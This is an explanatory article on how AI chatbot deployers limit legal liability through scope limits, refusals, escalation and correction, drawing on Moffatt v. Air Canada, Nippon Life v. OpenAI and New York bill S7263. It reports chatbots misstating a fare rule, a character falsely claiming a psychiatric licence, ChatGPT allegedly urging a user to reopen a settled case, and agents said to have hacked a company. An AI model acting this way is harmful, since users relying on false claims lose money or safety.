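# How deployers limit liability for AI answers: restricting scope, declining, handing over to people and correcting errors

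## How a wrong AI answer becomes a legal claim

Liability for AI answers is the legal responsibility an organisation bears when an AI system gives out false information and someone suffers a loss as a result. Such a system usually has a *developer*, which builds or trains the model, and a *deployer*, which offers the system to users under its own name. An airline with a chatbot on its website is a deployer, as is a bank with a telephone assistant. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

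A deployer has four main ways to limit what it may have to pay. It can restrict the subjects the system covers and the sources it uses (*bounded scope*). It can make the system decline some questions. It can pass a conversation to a person who can act on it (*escalation*). After the system gives a wrong answer, the deployer can change or withdraw the answer, tell the people who received it and compensate them for their loss (*correction*). How much each measure protects the deployer depends on the type of claim, because each branch of law requires a claimant to prove different elements, and a measure defeats a claim only if it removes one of them.

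### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known claim over a chatbot's answer, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned a few hundred Canadian dollars and was decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about the airline's reduced bereavement fares. According to the decision, the chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the same site, but under the policy on that page, customers could not get the fare if they asked after completing their travel.

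Moffatt also telephoned the airline that day. A representative said the bereavement fare was about C$380 for each flight, but there is no evidence that they discussed whether a passenger could apply afterwards. Moffatt bought the outbound ticket on 11 November for C$794.98 and the return on 16 November for C$845.38, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Moffatt and the airline then exchanged emails for months. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Three days later a representative admitted that the reply contained "misleading words", pointed to the link, and wrote that Air Canada had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The airline also offered a C$200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, which Moffatt did not take.

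Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as one of *negligent misrepresentation*. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance led to a loss. Rivers found that Air Canada owed a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. In response to the claim of negligence, Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, and rejected its argument about reliance for the same reason. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare, because Moffatt had looked into discounts before booking and then pursued the refund for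 months, which suggested that the price mattered.

Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. (This is C$10 too little, because the ticket prices in the decision add up to C$1,640.36 and Rivers used C$1,630.36.) Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. Rivers deducted nothing for the coupon the airline had offered, because Moffatt had not accepted it.

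The ruling binds no other court. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), written within days of the decision, Steve Hedley, a law professor at University College Cork, described it as a low-level decision that analyses the problem only superficially, though he expected many more like it. Wong, in *Chatbots duty of care*, calls it apparently the only authority directly on point, and observes that Rivers found the duty of care without reference to earlier cases. Air Canada also offered little defence. It relied on the terms of its tariff but did not supply a copy of them. In McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the technology lawyer Barry Sookman notes that the airline might have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer was wrong without being negligent. It also apparently did not invoke any website terms that disclaimed liability.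 The case is therefore a good guide to what happens when a deployer brings no evidence, but a much weaker guide to what would happen if it brought detailed test results.

If the chatbot had answered questions about fare rules only with the text of Air Canada's own policy page, there would probably have been no false statement and no claim. Moffatt would also have learned the rule in time to request the reduction before flying or decide not to travel. Simply declining to answer would probably have protected Air Canada just as well, but Moffatt might then have guessed at the rule, paid the same fares and had nobody to claim against.

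The customer also spoke by telephone to a representative, who discussed the size of the discount but did not correct the chatbot's error. Nothing in the decision suggests that the representative knew what the chatbot had just told the customer. With a handover that included the chat transcript, the representative might have caught the error. It is unclear whether the call came before or after the first booking, but the customer did not buy the return ticket until five days later, and that ticket accounted for about C$340 of the loss, slightly more than half.

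For a while, the airline could also have corrected the error. Moffatt applied on 17 November, the day before the flight home, and a member of staff who read the application at once could perhaps still have fixed the fare for that leg. By February the airline could only compensate Moffatt, and paying the whole difference then would have cost it roughly C$160 less than it ended up paying. Updating the chatbot was worthwhile for future customers, but it did not compensate Moffatt or anybody else who had received the same answer.

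### Whose statement is it, and whose carelessness?

Rivers concluded in one paragraph that the chatbot's words were Air Canada's. England has no ruling on the point. The fullest treatment there is a reasoned opinion by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, on how existing law applies to unintended harm. They drafted it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges, lawyers and industry figures backed by the Ministry of Justice, and the Taskforce published it in July 2026. The opinion does not bind judges, but Mishcon de Reya predicts in *AI and liability* (2026) that they will find it persuasive.

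The taskforce says that an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. Nor can anybody be *vicariously* liable for it, as an employer is for an employee's wrongs, because vicarious liability requires another person who did the wrong. Whittaker, who sat in the expert group behind the taskforce's statement, adds in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that an employer can still be vicariously liable for a member of staff who misuses an AI tool. A claimant suing over a chatbot's false statement must therefore find a person or company that made the statement, had it made on its behalf, or adopted it.

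The deployer will usually be the one treated as making a chatbot's statements. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to count as making statements to a chatbot's users, and expects attention to focus on the company that uses the chatbot, for example in customer service. If a business presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority, a court would probably attribute the words to that business. Slaughter and May report the taskforce's view that a company probably has no responsibility for accuracy if it merely passes on output, tells users that an AI system generated it, and has no knowledge or belief about whether it is true. Even then, the company may have implied something about how well it tested the tool. Customers ask an airline about its fares because it knows them, so the airline will find it hard to argue that it is merely passing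 on its chatbot's output.

Wong argues that the duty of care should depend on what the provider presents the chatbot as able to do, so a firm selling an "intelligent assistant" may owe the standard of care expected of a human secretary. Wong doubts that a general disclaimer could eliminate the duty, because it would be odd to let a human adviser avoid liability that way after giving detailed medical or legal advice for a fee.

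The taskforce would judge carelessness by a deployer's decisions about design, testing and deployment, and would not treat a false output as negligent in itself. A deployer that tested thoroughly and fixed what it found therefore has a defence, and a customer who received a wrong answer from it may have no claim. The customer also has to prove what happened inside the company without having seen its documents. The taskforce's remedy is that a court can draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep records, or take a more generous view of the claimant's evidence. Similarly, when Air Canada, which knew its own prices, gave no evidence of what a bereavement fare would have cost, Rivers inferred that the airline had no evidence that would help it and adopted Moffatt's figure of C$380.

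Causation in English law normally turns on whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. With a chatbot, this raises two questions. The first is whether the customer would have bought the ticket anyway, which is an ordinary question about a person. The second is whether more careful testing would have led to a different answer, which is harder because nobody may be able to reconstruct why the model produced the answer it did. Experts could rerun the system with other inputs or safeguards and compare the results. Sometimes several firms each contribute to a single harm through a breach of duty, for example a developer with a faulty model and a deployer with out-of-date documents. The final version of the statement adds that the claimant may then, in some circumstances, succeed by proving that one breach *materially contributed* to the damage, as Mishcon de Reya explain.

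Two defences remain. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the taskforce holds a developer or deployer liable for what an AI system does autonomously unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. False answers from a language model can hardly be called unforeseeable, since both regulators and developers warn of them. A court can also reduce damages for *contributory negligence*, the claimant's own share of the fault. The taskforce's example is a driver who follows an AI-planned route knowing that it leads into avoidable hazards. The taskforce thinks a court is less likely to find contributory negligence by a private user than by a commercial one.

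Some writers want a simpler rule. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue that an AI agent is the agent of whoever deploys it and that the law should treat it so. A company is liable for inaccuracies its human writers put into its summaries, and a contract that a human representative signs in its name binds it. If the same company could escape by substituting software, they reason, it would have a motive to replace people with machines exactly where the machines are worse. They accept that under their rule some AI lawyers, doctors and influencers might never make a profit. (They also present "separate legal entity" as Air Canada's own argument. The phrase is Rivers's reading of the airline's position, which was that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, a chatbot included.)

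The point about incentives is good, but it does not by itself require treating the software as an agent. Courts have long held businesses to their computers' output by treating the computer as a tool. Sookman cites a 1972 case in which a United States appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. The Jurisdiction Taskforce also holds the deployer responsible in most customer-service cases, while denying that an AI system can be anyone's employee. The two views can lead to different results when the deployer has been careful. Suppose an airline tests its assistant well and the assistant still misstates a refund rule. If a court judges the answer as it would an employee's, the answer looks careless, because a clerk who misreads the fare rules to a customer has made a careless statement, however good the clerk's training. If the court instead judges the airline's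 design and testing, it may find no carelessness, and the customer would then bear the loss. Schneier and Sanders are saying what the law should be and the taskforce what it probably is, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But for customers to recover for errors that good testing misses, the law would need something like the approach Schneier and Sanders propose.

When a chatbot makes a promise rather than giving information, the customer may also have a claim under agency law. The doctrine of *apparent authority* binds a business to what its representative seemed entitled to agree to. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a Syracuse University law journal, argues for applying this doctrine to customer-service chatbots. A customer who won on this basis would hold the company to its bargain without having to prove negligence.

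### Claims that do not depend on a customer's reliance

Few people will go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. Consumer protection law partly makes up for this, because a regulator can act on a pattern of small losses. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the United Kingdom, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The guidance states that a business is responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may be ordered to compensate customers. The guidance is not itself legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but the statutes it is based on are.

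In a consumer protection case, the regulator has to show that the business misled consumers, by what it told them or left out, or otherwise treated them unfairly. A deployer can affect whether answers are true and how long a false one goes uncorrected. The CMA expects businesses to test the system before launch, have someone with suitable experience review conversations regularly, and quickly fix prompts or workflows when answers go wrong, especially where the system reaches many people or vulnerable ones. Correction is therefore part of complying with the law, whereas in Moffatt it was an afterthought. Refusing to answer is less safe here, because the CMA also tells businesses to give customers the information they need for informed decisions and not to make it difficult for them to exercise their rights. An assistant that refused every question about refunds, with nowhere else to ask, might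 make it difficult for customers to exercise those rights.

Consumer law can also strengthen a private claim. Shortly after the Moffatt ruling, the London barrister Matthew Hoyle argued on a private-law mailing list that under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a statement like the chatbot's would automatically become a term of the customer's contract, and that the Act forbids traders to contract out of this. If Hoyle is right, a customer in Moffatt's position in England could simply sue for breach of contract.

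In *defamation*, the injured person is the one the answer describes, who may never have used the system. The claim requires that the statement is defamatory, that the defendant published it to others and, in England, that it caused or is likely to cause serious harm to reputation. The injured person need not have relied on the statement. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, for example, is suing in Ontario over a Google AI summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

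In defamation, it can be hard to decide who counts as the publisher of an AI answer. The taskforce's draft sorted publishers into those who create defamatory material and those who pass it on. Under its final statement, the test is whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication, which is more likely if they reviewed the output beforehand or deployed the AI system in order to publish to the public in the course of business. Human review, which counts as good practice in negligence, can therefore help to make a deployer a publisher. But without review, Whittaker reports, several common defences will not be available for wholly AI-generated statements. Warnings that the text may be false can affect both its meaning and the harm it does, but courts have differed over how much weight to give them. A Georgia court found for the developer in Walters v. OpenAI in 2025, partly because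 of its warnings, while a Munich court in 2026 rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI summaries blindly.

Under *product liability*, a claimant must prove a defect and the damage it caused, but the defendant is liable even if it took care. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 limits this strict liability to death, personal injury and damage to private property, and, on the taskforce's reading, to AI inside physical products such as robots. Software alone probably does not count as "goods". A chatbot's wrong answer about a fare falls outside the Act because the loss is purely financial, and probably also because the chatbot is only software. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, announced in July 2025 that it would review how the Act treats pure software. If the Act came to cover chatbots, a deployer could protect itself against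 claims for bodily harm only by stopping dangerous answers from going out.

The last route is *unlicensed professional practice*. On 1 May 2026 the Pennsylvania Department of State sued Character Technologies, whose platform lets users create chatbot characters. As Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* describes it, the complaint relies on a decades-old Medical Practice Act, not a new AI statute. A "doctor" character named Emilie allegedly told an investigator that it was a psychiatrist licensed in the state. One chatbot gave an invalid licence number, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI Over Fake Medical Claim*. The state is seeking a court order to stop the conduct. When Duane Morris wrote, no court had ruled on the allegations.

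Private claimants have taken up the same theory. Nippon Life, an insurer, sued OpenAI in March 2026 for practising law without a licence, after a woman who had settled with the insurer tried to reopen her case on ChatGPT's advice (Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026)). In May, OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that the people who misuse the tool are responsible (Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026)). A suit in July claimed unlicensed practice of medicine, over advice that allegedly almost killed a Florida man. In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that ChatGPT had designed the schedule their daughter followed to taper off the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

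These are allegations, and it is far from settled that a licensing statute can apply to a chatbot. If it can, what the state must prove seems very different from what Moffatt had to prove. Pennsylvania's Act makes it unlawful to hold oneself out as a licensed doctor without being one, so the state need not show that the advice was wrong or that a patient followed it. Firm limits on what the system may claim to be, and on which professional services it attempts, would therefore help the deployer in a way that better answers would not.

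### Less harm, less liability, or a loss that lands elsewhere

A measure that defeats legal claims does not necessarily prevent losses. A measure *reduces harm* if fewer people lose money, health or reputation, or if they lose less. It *reduces liability* if the deployer pays less. *Risk shifting* occurs when the deployer pays less but the total loss stays the same, because users or others bear the difference. The clearest example is an *exclusion clause*, a contract term that tries to remove or cap liability whatever the user believed. A *warning* that answers may be wrong reduces harm if it leads people to check the answer, but only shifts the loss if it does not.

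Declining a question can prevent a wrong answer, but it can also leave someone without a right one. In a *policy refusal*, the system declines because a rule requires it, even if it could have answered well. In an *abstention*, it declines because it is not confident enough that its answer is right.

A hypothetical airline's assistant receives 100,000 questions a month. If it answers them all, it gets 5% wrong. A right answer is worth $3 to the user, a wrong one costs them $60, and a refusal costs them $2 in time and trouble. For 2% of the wrong answers, the user makes a claim and the airline pays $60.

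If the airline answers every question, it gives 5,000 wrong answers, which cause $300,000 of losses. It pays 100 claims, totaling $6,000, and its customers bear the other $294,000. The right answers are worth $285,000 to customers, so as a group they end up $9,000 worse off. The table compares this with three alternatives.

| What the airline does | Wrong answers | Airline pays in claims | Users' overall position, after compensation |
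|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 5,000 | $6,000 | −$9,000 |
| Corrects its sources, so that half the wrong answers become right | 2,500 | $3,000 | +$145,500 |
| Adds an exclusion clause that stops half the claims | 5,000 | $3,000 | −$12,000 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | $0 | −$200,000 |

Better sources and the exclusion clause each save the airline $3,000, but better sources leave its customers $157,500 better off than the clause does. Refusing every question reduces the airline's claims bill to zero but is by far the worst outcome for the people asking. Each wrong answer costs the airline an average of $1.20 and the user $60, so an airline that looks only at its claims bill has little reason to pay for better sources when a clause is cheaper.

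The figures understate some costs. Moffatt's C$650.88 had grown to C$812.02 by the end, not counting the hours Air Canada's staff spent on the emails and the defence, and a regulator's fine could exceed many years of individual claims. Including these costs would give the airline more reason to prefer the better sources. A flat $2 for a refusal is about right for a traveller who can look up a baggage limit elsewhere, but much too low for one stranded at night with nobody to ask.

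## Deciding which questions the system may answer

The airline in the example treated all 100,000 questions alike, but a mistake about a refund can cost a passenger far more than a mistake about a baggage limit. A deployer therefore does better to decide for each class of question whether the system may answer it.

The deployer starts by listing what people ask. Most of the list comes from chat logs, call-centre records and searches on the company's website. It should include questions the company would rather not receive, because passengers will ask an airline's assistant whether it is safe to fly after an operation, even if the airline built it for something else. For each class of question, the deployer estimates how much an error would harm the user and checks whether there is an authoritative source, meaning a document that settles the answer and that a member of staff keeps up to date.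 The deployer then uses these findings to choose one of four treatments.

| | An authoritative source exists | No authoritative source exists |
|---|---|---|
| **A wrong answer costs a lot** | Fixed text ("Can I claim the bereavement fare after I travel?") | No answer, with directions to someone who can help ("Is it safe for me to fly after surgery?") |
| **A wrong answer costs little** | Answer drawn only from approved documents ("Does a pushchair count as hand luggage?") | Free answer ("What is there to do in Toronto in November?") |

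A fixed text is a reply that staff have written and approved in advance. It suits only questions that have the same answer for everyone. If the rule depends on the ticket, the deployer needs a *template*, which is a fixed text with blanks that the booking system fills in.

The table leaves out the cost of refusing, and a deployer that considers only the cost of errors will refuse too often. Suppose a right answer is worth $3, as before, a wrong one costs L dollars and a refusal costs R dollars. If a share p of the answers in a class is wrong, answering is worth 3(1 − p) − Lp on average and refusing is worth −R, so answering is better when p is below (3 + R)/(3 + L). With the earlier figures of $60 for a wrong answer and $2 for a refusal, the limit is about 7.9%. If a wrong answer costs $600, which is nearer to what Moffatt lost, the limit drops to 0.8%. But if a refusal leaves the passenger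 stranded and costs $100, answering is worthwhile at error rates up to 17%, even when a wrong answer costs $600.

### How each limit works and how it fails

The simplest limit is an instruction to the model to discuss only one subject, such as flights. The model usually follows it, but later text in the conversation can override it, so deployers add controls outside the model.

A *topic classifier* is a separate program, often a small language model, that assigns each message to a class before the main model replies. It misses some forbidden questions and blocks some permitted ones. Suppose 2,000 of the airline's 100,000 questions belong to a forbidden class, and the classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of the permitted questions. It then stops 1,900 forbidden questions, lets 100 through and refuses 1,960 permitted ones. More than half of its refusals are mistakes, although its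 error rates look low. Unusual wording leads to more mistakes. For example, "My grandmother died and I've already flown, what now?" is about a refund but contains neither "refund" nor "fare".

Deployers usually use *retrieval* to make a system answer from approved documents. They split the documents into short passages. When a question arrives, a search program finds the passages closest to it in meaning, and the model receives them with an instruction to answer only from them. The search can pick the wrong document because it measures similarity without checking whether the document is current or applies to the customer's country. Last year's refund policy and another country's policy both resemble the correct one almost word for word. Deleting old versions and labelling each document with its country and expiry date prevents many of these errors.

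The model can also misread the right document. It may drop an exception, or combine a 90-day deadline from one paragraph with a condition from another. A link to the source does not solve this. The chatbot's reply to Moffatt linked to the page that contradicted it.

To catch such misreadings, a second model compares each claim in the draft with the retrieved passage, and the system blocks or rewrites any claim the passage does not support. If Air Canada had run this check against the linked page, it would have had a good chance of stopping the reply. But the check cannot detect that a page is out of date, so an answer that accurately repeats an old policy will pass. The second model may also misread the passage in the same way as the first.

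Long conversations weaken all of these controls. A user who begins with general questions about refunds may write "so what should I do?" twenty messages later. A classifier that reads one message at a time will find nothing to block in that question. By then, the model is also basing its answers partly on the user's unverified account of events. A deployer can classify the conversation as a whole and repeat the search at every turn, but this requires more computing and probably causes more wrongful refusals.

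### Information and professional advice

In law and medicine, the deployer also has to consider licensing rules, which generally let people publish information but reserve some kinds of advice for licensed professionals. The lawyer Eran Kahana, in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, draws the line where a system moves from comparative information to a legal conclusion about a particular user's situation. In Kahana's test case, from 2011, a buyer asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, whether the warranty on a used car is reasonable. Siri replies that it has compared the terms with those of thirteen other dealers and that the buyer will not find a better deal in the region. Kahana thinks this comes close to the line. But the answer is useful to the buyer, and lawyers do not compare warranties for people buying used cars.

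Courts have not settled on one test for what counts as practising law, and the definition varies by state. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), South Carolina's Supreme Court held in 2014 that LegalZoom, a website that prepares legal documents for a fee, was not practising law when it helped customers fill in forms from their own entries. The legal ethics lawyer Anthony Davis told the same outlet that the definition often amounts to whatever lawyers do.

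In *GPT, Esquire*, Pierga (2026) borrows a test from a 1980 Minnesota case. Under that test, a lawyer-client relationship forms whenever someone seeks and receives legal advice from a lawyer in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. The test helps to identify advice, but it was made to decide when a lawyer owes duties to someone, not when an unlicensed person or company has broken the law.

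Deployers have difficulty separating requests for legal information from requests for legal advice because both concern the same topic. "What does it mean if a court dismisses a case with prejudice?" is a request for information, while "Here is my settlement, can I reopen it?" is a request for advice. A classifier trained to detect legal subjects would block both. To separate them, it has to detect other signs, such as an uploaded contract or a request for a decision. Even then, a user can ask the general question and apply the answer to their own case.

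Refusing medical questions needs particular care. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT made him put off treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung. If the system had merely declined to discuss his health, he might have waited as long. A fixed text could instead list the warning signs of a clot and tell anyone who has them to seek urgent care. This is general information, and it would probably have served him better than a refusal.

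### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI could become an early test of this line. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) sets out the allegations. Graciela Dela Torre had claimed long-term disability benefits under her employer's policy with Nippon Life. In January 2024 she settled and signed a release giving up any future claims. A year later she doubted the settlement, and her lawyer told her that the release prevented her from reopening the case. She uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted", and ChatGPT allegedly replied that she was.

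Dela Torre dismissed her lawyers and represented herself. The court refused to reopen the case in February 2025, but by then she had sued another insurer, and she later added Nippon Life as a defendant in that suit. According to the complaint, she prepared at least 44 filings with ChatGPT's help, one of which cited a case that does not exist.

Nippon Life sued OpenAI, but not Dela Torre, on 4 March 2026 in the federal court for northern Illinois. It alleges that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, abused the court's process and practised law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation, including its defence costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order to stop OpenAI from practising law in the state. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, points out that Nippon Life relies on a statute from the mid-1800s about unlicensed individuals.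 A 1917 Illinois Act that forbids corporations to provide legal services looks like a better fit, but Nippon Life did not plead it.

Nippon Life, the claimant, did not use ChatGPT or agree to OpenAI's terms. A warning or contract term addressed to users is therefore a much weaker defense against its claim than it would be against a claim by Dela Torre.

RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that OpenAI argued, in a motion to dismiss filed in May, that ChatGPT does not practise law because it is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that it was up to the judge in her cases to decide whether her arguments were proper. It also argued that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge and intent that the claims about the contract and the court's process require.

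Nippon Life replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT. It says that OpenAI showed the necessary intent in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. The insurer also cited OpenAI's account of how its AI agents hacked another company. OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and acting on what they knew, which Nippon Life contrasts with the claim that ChatGPT merely predicts words. The case was still pending when Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026.

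Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as a legal aid while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are easier to reconcile than Kalish allows, because a book of legal forms also helps people who represent themselves, without any understanding of the law. But a book of forms cannot read a lawyer's letter and tell the client that the lawyer is wrong, and Nippon Life's case is strongest on this point.

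### Kahana's case for a built-in limit

Kahana faults OpenAI for building a system that had no mechanism for refusing to give tailored legal conclusions, even though OpenAI had advertised that ChatGPT could pass the bar exam and OpenAI could foresee that people would use it in real disputes. Kahana regards the invented citation as a side issue and would treat the case as one of product defect. In American law, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Kahana's proposed alternative has hard-coded refusals that no user can override, and it shows users what information it lacks about their court and the state of their case. Independent reviewers would examine the system before anyone used it for legal work.

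This would give courts an easier question to decide than whether each answer was correct. A court could examine the controls once, and its finding would apply to every user. Kahana accepts that no court has yet applied product liability to generative AI in this way. Another obstacle is that Nippon Life's loss is mainly legal fees, and American product liability law generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law.

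The engineering is also harder than the proposal suggests. A deployer can automate the refusal, but a classifier must first recognise that a draft reply contains a tailored legal conclusion, and any classifier that reads ordinary language will sometimes be wrong. A deployer with no control is clearly at fault, but if it has one that misses 5% of cases, the court has to decide whether that rate is reasonable, which brings back much of the argument about individual answers.

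A refusal may not have been the best reply to Dela Torre either. A lawyer had already given her correct advice. An accurate answer would have confirmed it and might have ended the matter, but a ban on tailored conclusions would block accurate answers as well as wrong ones. A refusal would have left her as suspicious as before and free to try another chatbot.

### A limit in the terms or in the system

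A deployer can also write the limit into its terms of service without changing the system. In October 2025, OpenAI's policies barred people from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, without a licensed professional's involvement. Bloomberg Government reported the following month that ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked, and that OpenAI said the model's behaviour had not changed. Some lawyers had nonetheless celebrated the revision as an end to legal advice from ChatGPT. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, Baker Donelson interpreted it as essentially an attempt to limit liability by giving notice.

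Unless users read the terms and go to a lawyer instead, this shifts risk onto them. They still get the same answers, but the company has a better argument if one of them sues. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who teaches AI policy at Washington University in St. Louis, told Bloomberg Government that if a user accused OpenAI of malpractice, the company might even countersue the user for breaking the terms.

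OpenAI has since changed the wording. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force in this version since 20 November 2026, forbid customers to build or offer AI tools that give *others* such advice without involving a licensed professional. On its face, this no longer covers a person who asks ChatGPT about her own case. It does cover a deployer that builds a legal or medical assistant on OpenAI's models. A deployer that breaks the rule could lose access to the models, in addition to facing any claims from its users. The policy also forbids customers to imply that the AI holds professional credentials.

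A limit that exists only in the terms can hurt the company that wrote it, because a clause that nobody enforces shows mainly that the company knew of the risk. Nippon Life's complaint cites a policy update of October 2024 as evidence that OpenAI saw the danger and changed its policy instead of its system. (The changelog of OpenAI's usage policies has no entry for that month, though the complaint may mean a different document, such as the terms of use. The date matters because an update from October 2025 would have come after Dela Torre's first filings.) A classifier with good test results, by contrast, is evidence of care under the English taskforce's approach, which judges a deployer by how it designed and tested its system.

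Companies can combine the two. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), for example, sets extra requirements for high-risk uses and mentions safeguards that may block some outputs in real time. A deployer that builds on another company's model still needs to test whether such safeguards cover the questions it forbids, since the developer may have designed them for different dangers.

### New York's two versions of a limit

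New York's legislature has considered making such a limit law. Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced bill S7263 in April 2025, and the Senate amended it on 26 May 2026. The original text (New York State Senate, *New York Senate Bill S07263*, 2025) and the amended text (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2025) would affect deployers very differently.

| | Original version | Amended version |
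|---|---|---|
| What the deployer may not permit | Any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it | Knowing impersonation of a real or fictitious licensed professional, where a person doing the same would break the licensing laws |
| Who can enforce it | Anyone who suffered damage | The attorney general |
| What the deployer may have to pay | Actual damages, plus legal costs if the breach was wilful | Up to $15,000 a day |
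| Excuse if a user gets round the limit | None | Yes, if the user did so intentionally |

Both versions apply to whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but exempt a developer that only licenses its technology to the deployer. A deployer cannot escape liability under either version by telling users that they are talking to a machine.

Under the original version, a deployer would have had to keep its system from answering tailored legal and medical questions, or risk a suit over each answer. Under the amended version, it mainly has to stop the system from posing as a professional, which is far easier to detect. The amended text describes chatbots like the "doctor" character in the Pennsylvania case. It probably does not describe ChatGPT's alleged advice to Dela Torre, because the allegations concern what ChatGPT told her, not any claim to be a lawyer.

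The bill excuses a deployer when a user intentionally circumvents "the terms of service or the safeguards" that the operator implemented to prevent impersonation. Because of the word "or", a deployer with no technical control could argue that its terms forbid users to make the chatbot play a doctor, and that a user who did so circumvented them. A court might answer that breaking a rule is not the same as circumventing it, or that the terms too must be capable of preventing the impersonation. If the deployer's reading prevailed, the bill would protect deployers that rely on the kind of paper limit that Kahana criticises.

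Gonzalez's stated aim was narrower than the bill's original text. Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, wrote of chatbots "hallucinating medical licenses" and said people should have the right to seek damages when a chatbot claims to be a doctor or lawyer. The amendment brings the prohibition closer to that aim but removes the right to damages. A penalty paid to the state may deter deployers, but it does not by itself compensate the person who followed the advice, who would have to seek compensation under another law.

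In Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), Roberts objected that the original bill would penalize a provider even if its chatbot disclosed that it was not a lawyer, should a court later decide that the chatbot's information was "substantive", a word the bill did not define. Roberts predicted that providers would disable anything close to legal help, and that people who cannot afford a lawyer would lose most. In *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, Perkins Coie also expected deployers to restrict or abandon legal and health uses. Roberts suggested banning only false claims of licensure, and the amended bill is much closer to that.

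How much people would lose from a broad ban depends on how good the advice is and what they would do without it. Demand is certainly large. People without lawyers brought half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025, according to Pierga, and Kalish cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18% of such people's filings. But neither figure measures whether AI helped them, and a federal court in Michigan fined one person without a lawyer $2,900 over invented material from an AI tool. Roberts is surely right that a broad ban would remove useful answers along with harmful ones, though nobody in this debate has measured how many of each there are.

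The amended bill had not become law as of the last recorded action. *NY S07263* (2025), a page on the legislative tracker LegiScan, shows that the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, and that by 1 June its companion bill in the Assembly had reached the stage before a final vote. The two-year session ends at the end of 2026, and a bill that has not passed by then has to start again.

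### Narrow systems in place of refusal

Some public bodies have built narrow systems for the people a ban would affect. Pierga reports that a "virtual assistant" in northern New York guides people without lawyers through federal court procedures, and that Alaska's courts have worked with the company LawDroid on a similar chatbot. A restricted system is well suited to explaining how to file a document, because the court is the authoritative source on that, but there is no such source on whether someone should file it.

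A narrow system could also make decisions that normally require a licence. Suppose a state lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the decisions after they are made. They then check a weekly sample.

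A topic classifier restricts which questions the system accepts, but this limit also restricts what the system can prescribe. It cannot prescribe a drug that is not on the list, however the conversation goes, so the worst prescription it can write is an unsuitable acne treatment. The list does not help a patient whose rash is misdiagnosed as acne.

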